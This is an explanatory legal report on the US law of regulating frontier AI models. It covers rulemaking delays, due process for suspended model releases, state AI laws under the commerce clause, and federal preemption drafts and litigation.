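Before a federal agency issues a binding rule, it must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the important ones. The White House budget office also reviews significant rules, usually both before and after the comment period. Mark and Scher put each review at up to 90 days and the comment period at 30 to 60 days, or longer for complex rules. With a 60-day comment period, these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer comments. If a frontier model stays current for about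 a year, a new testing standard could arrive after the model it was meant for is out of date.

Collecting standard information from ten or more companies needs separate clearance. Mark and Scher put the total at 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268, apparently because they left the final 60-day review out of the total. The clearance can overlap with the rulemaking, though a new set of questions may require another clearance.

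One proposal is for Congress to exempt AI regulation from public comment and White House review. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause". An appeals court allowed this for rules that let the government revoke the licences of pilots it considered security threats, even though the government issued them more than a year after the September 11 attacks. But courts interpret the exception narrowly, so a statute would be a safer basis for skipping comment.

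If Congress exempted test standards from public comment entirely, the agency could miss warnings from outside experts that a test is easy to cheat or measures the wrong thing. Congress could instead let a new standard take effect at once but expire after a year unless the agency confirms it after public comment. Another option is to put the general duty in a binding rule and the test methods in guidance, which needs no comment period. The FAA's one-in-a-billion figure is in such guidance. But guidance is not binding, so the agency would have to consider a developer's argument that a different test was just as good.

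### Fair procedure when a release is refused or halted

The Constitution forbids the government to take someone's property without due process. A company has a protected property interest in a licence only if the law entitles it to one, and hoping for approval is not enough. A developer whose model is already on sale therefore has a stronger claim than one still waiting for permission. Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify when the entitlement begins and to make licences expire unless renewed.

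Courts decide how much procedure due process requires by weighing three factors under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the importance of the private interest, the risk of a mistake and how much additional procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of that procedure. A developer whose model is worth billions of dollars and whose test results are open to interpretation could expect written reasons, access to the main evidence, and a chance to respond before an impartial official.

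The government may act first and hold a hearing afterward when public safety requires it. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy food that inspectors considered rotten without first giving the owner a hearing, since the owner could sue for damages if the inspectors were wrong. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders follow the same logic, but a court may expect the hearing to follow quickly, because each week off the market is costly.

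Anthropic received none of this publicly in the June suspension. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a watchdog group sued in September 2026 for records of the federal review of AI models, which the group called a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

### State bans and interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. A law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, under a test known as *Pike* balancing. Developers usually release one model for the whole country, so one state's strict law can in effect set a national rule.

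A state law is not invalid just because it mostly affects businesses in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A state ban on releasing dangerous models to its own residents would have a similar defence, but a law that tried to control training or sales entirely outside the state would be harder to defend.

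In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of minimal regulation. The department created a task force for this in a January memo, which named interference with interstate commerce as one ground for a challenge. The order does not cancel any state law by itself. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with airline law, where Congress itself displaced state rules.

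In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. An official told Fox News that this was the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, xAI argued that the law violated its right to free speech and regulated conduct outside Colorado. The department instead argued that the law violated equal protection by allowing some discrimination to promote diversity. That objection would not work against a law on catastrophic risk. By July Colorado had repealed the law (Sequeira, 2026, in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), so the suit may never produce a ruling on the free speech and interstate arguments.

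States can also act without an AI statute. In October eight of them sued OpenAI under ordinary consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests (Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*).

### Federal minimums and federal ceilings

Congress has much clearer power than the president to displace state law. It can set a minimum and let states require more, or it can take over a field and exclude state rules, even stricter ones.

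Federal regulation displaces state law to different degrees for reactors and drugs. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors, although in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new plants on economic grounds. For drugs, the Court held in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that a patient who had lost an arm could sue under state law over an inadequate warning, even though the FDA had approved it. An AI law should therefore specify whether federal approval protects a developer from state lawsuits.

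The effect of federal preemption on state AI laws depends heavily on its wording. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft bill Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment, so a state ban on deploying a dangerous model would seem to survive. But Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal standards. Those laws regulate both development and release, so courts might have to separate the two.

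Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. Developers would have one set of rules, which is valuable for a product released everywhere at once. But if the federal standard proved too weak, no state could correct it until the three years had passed.
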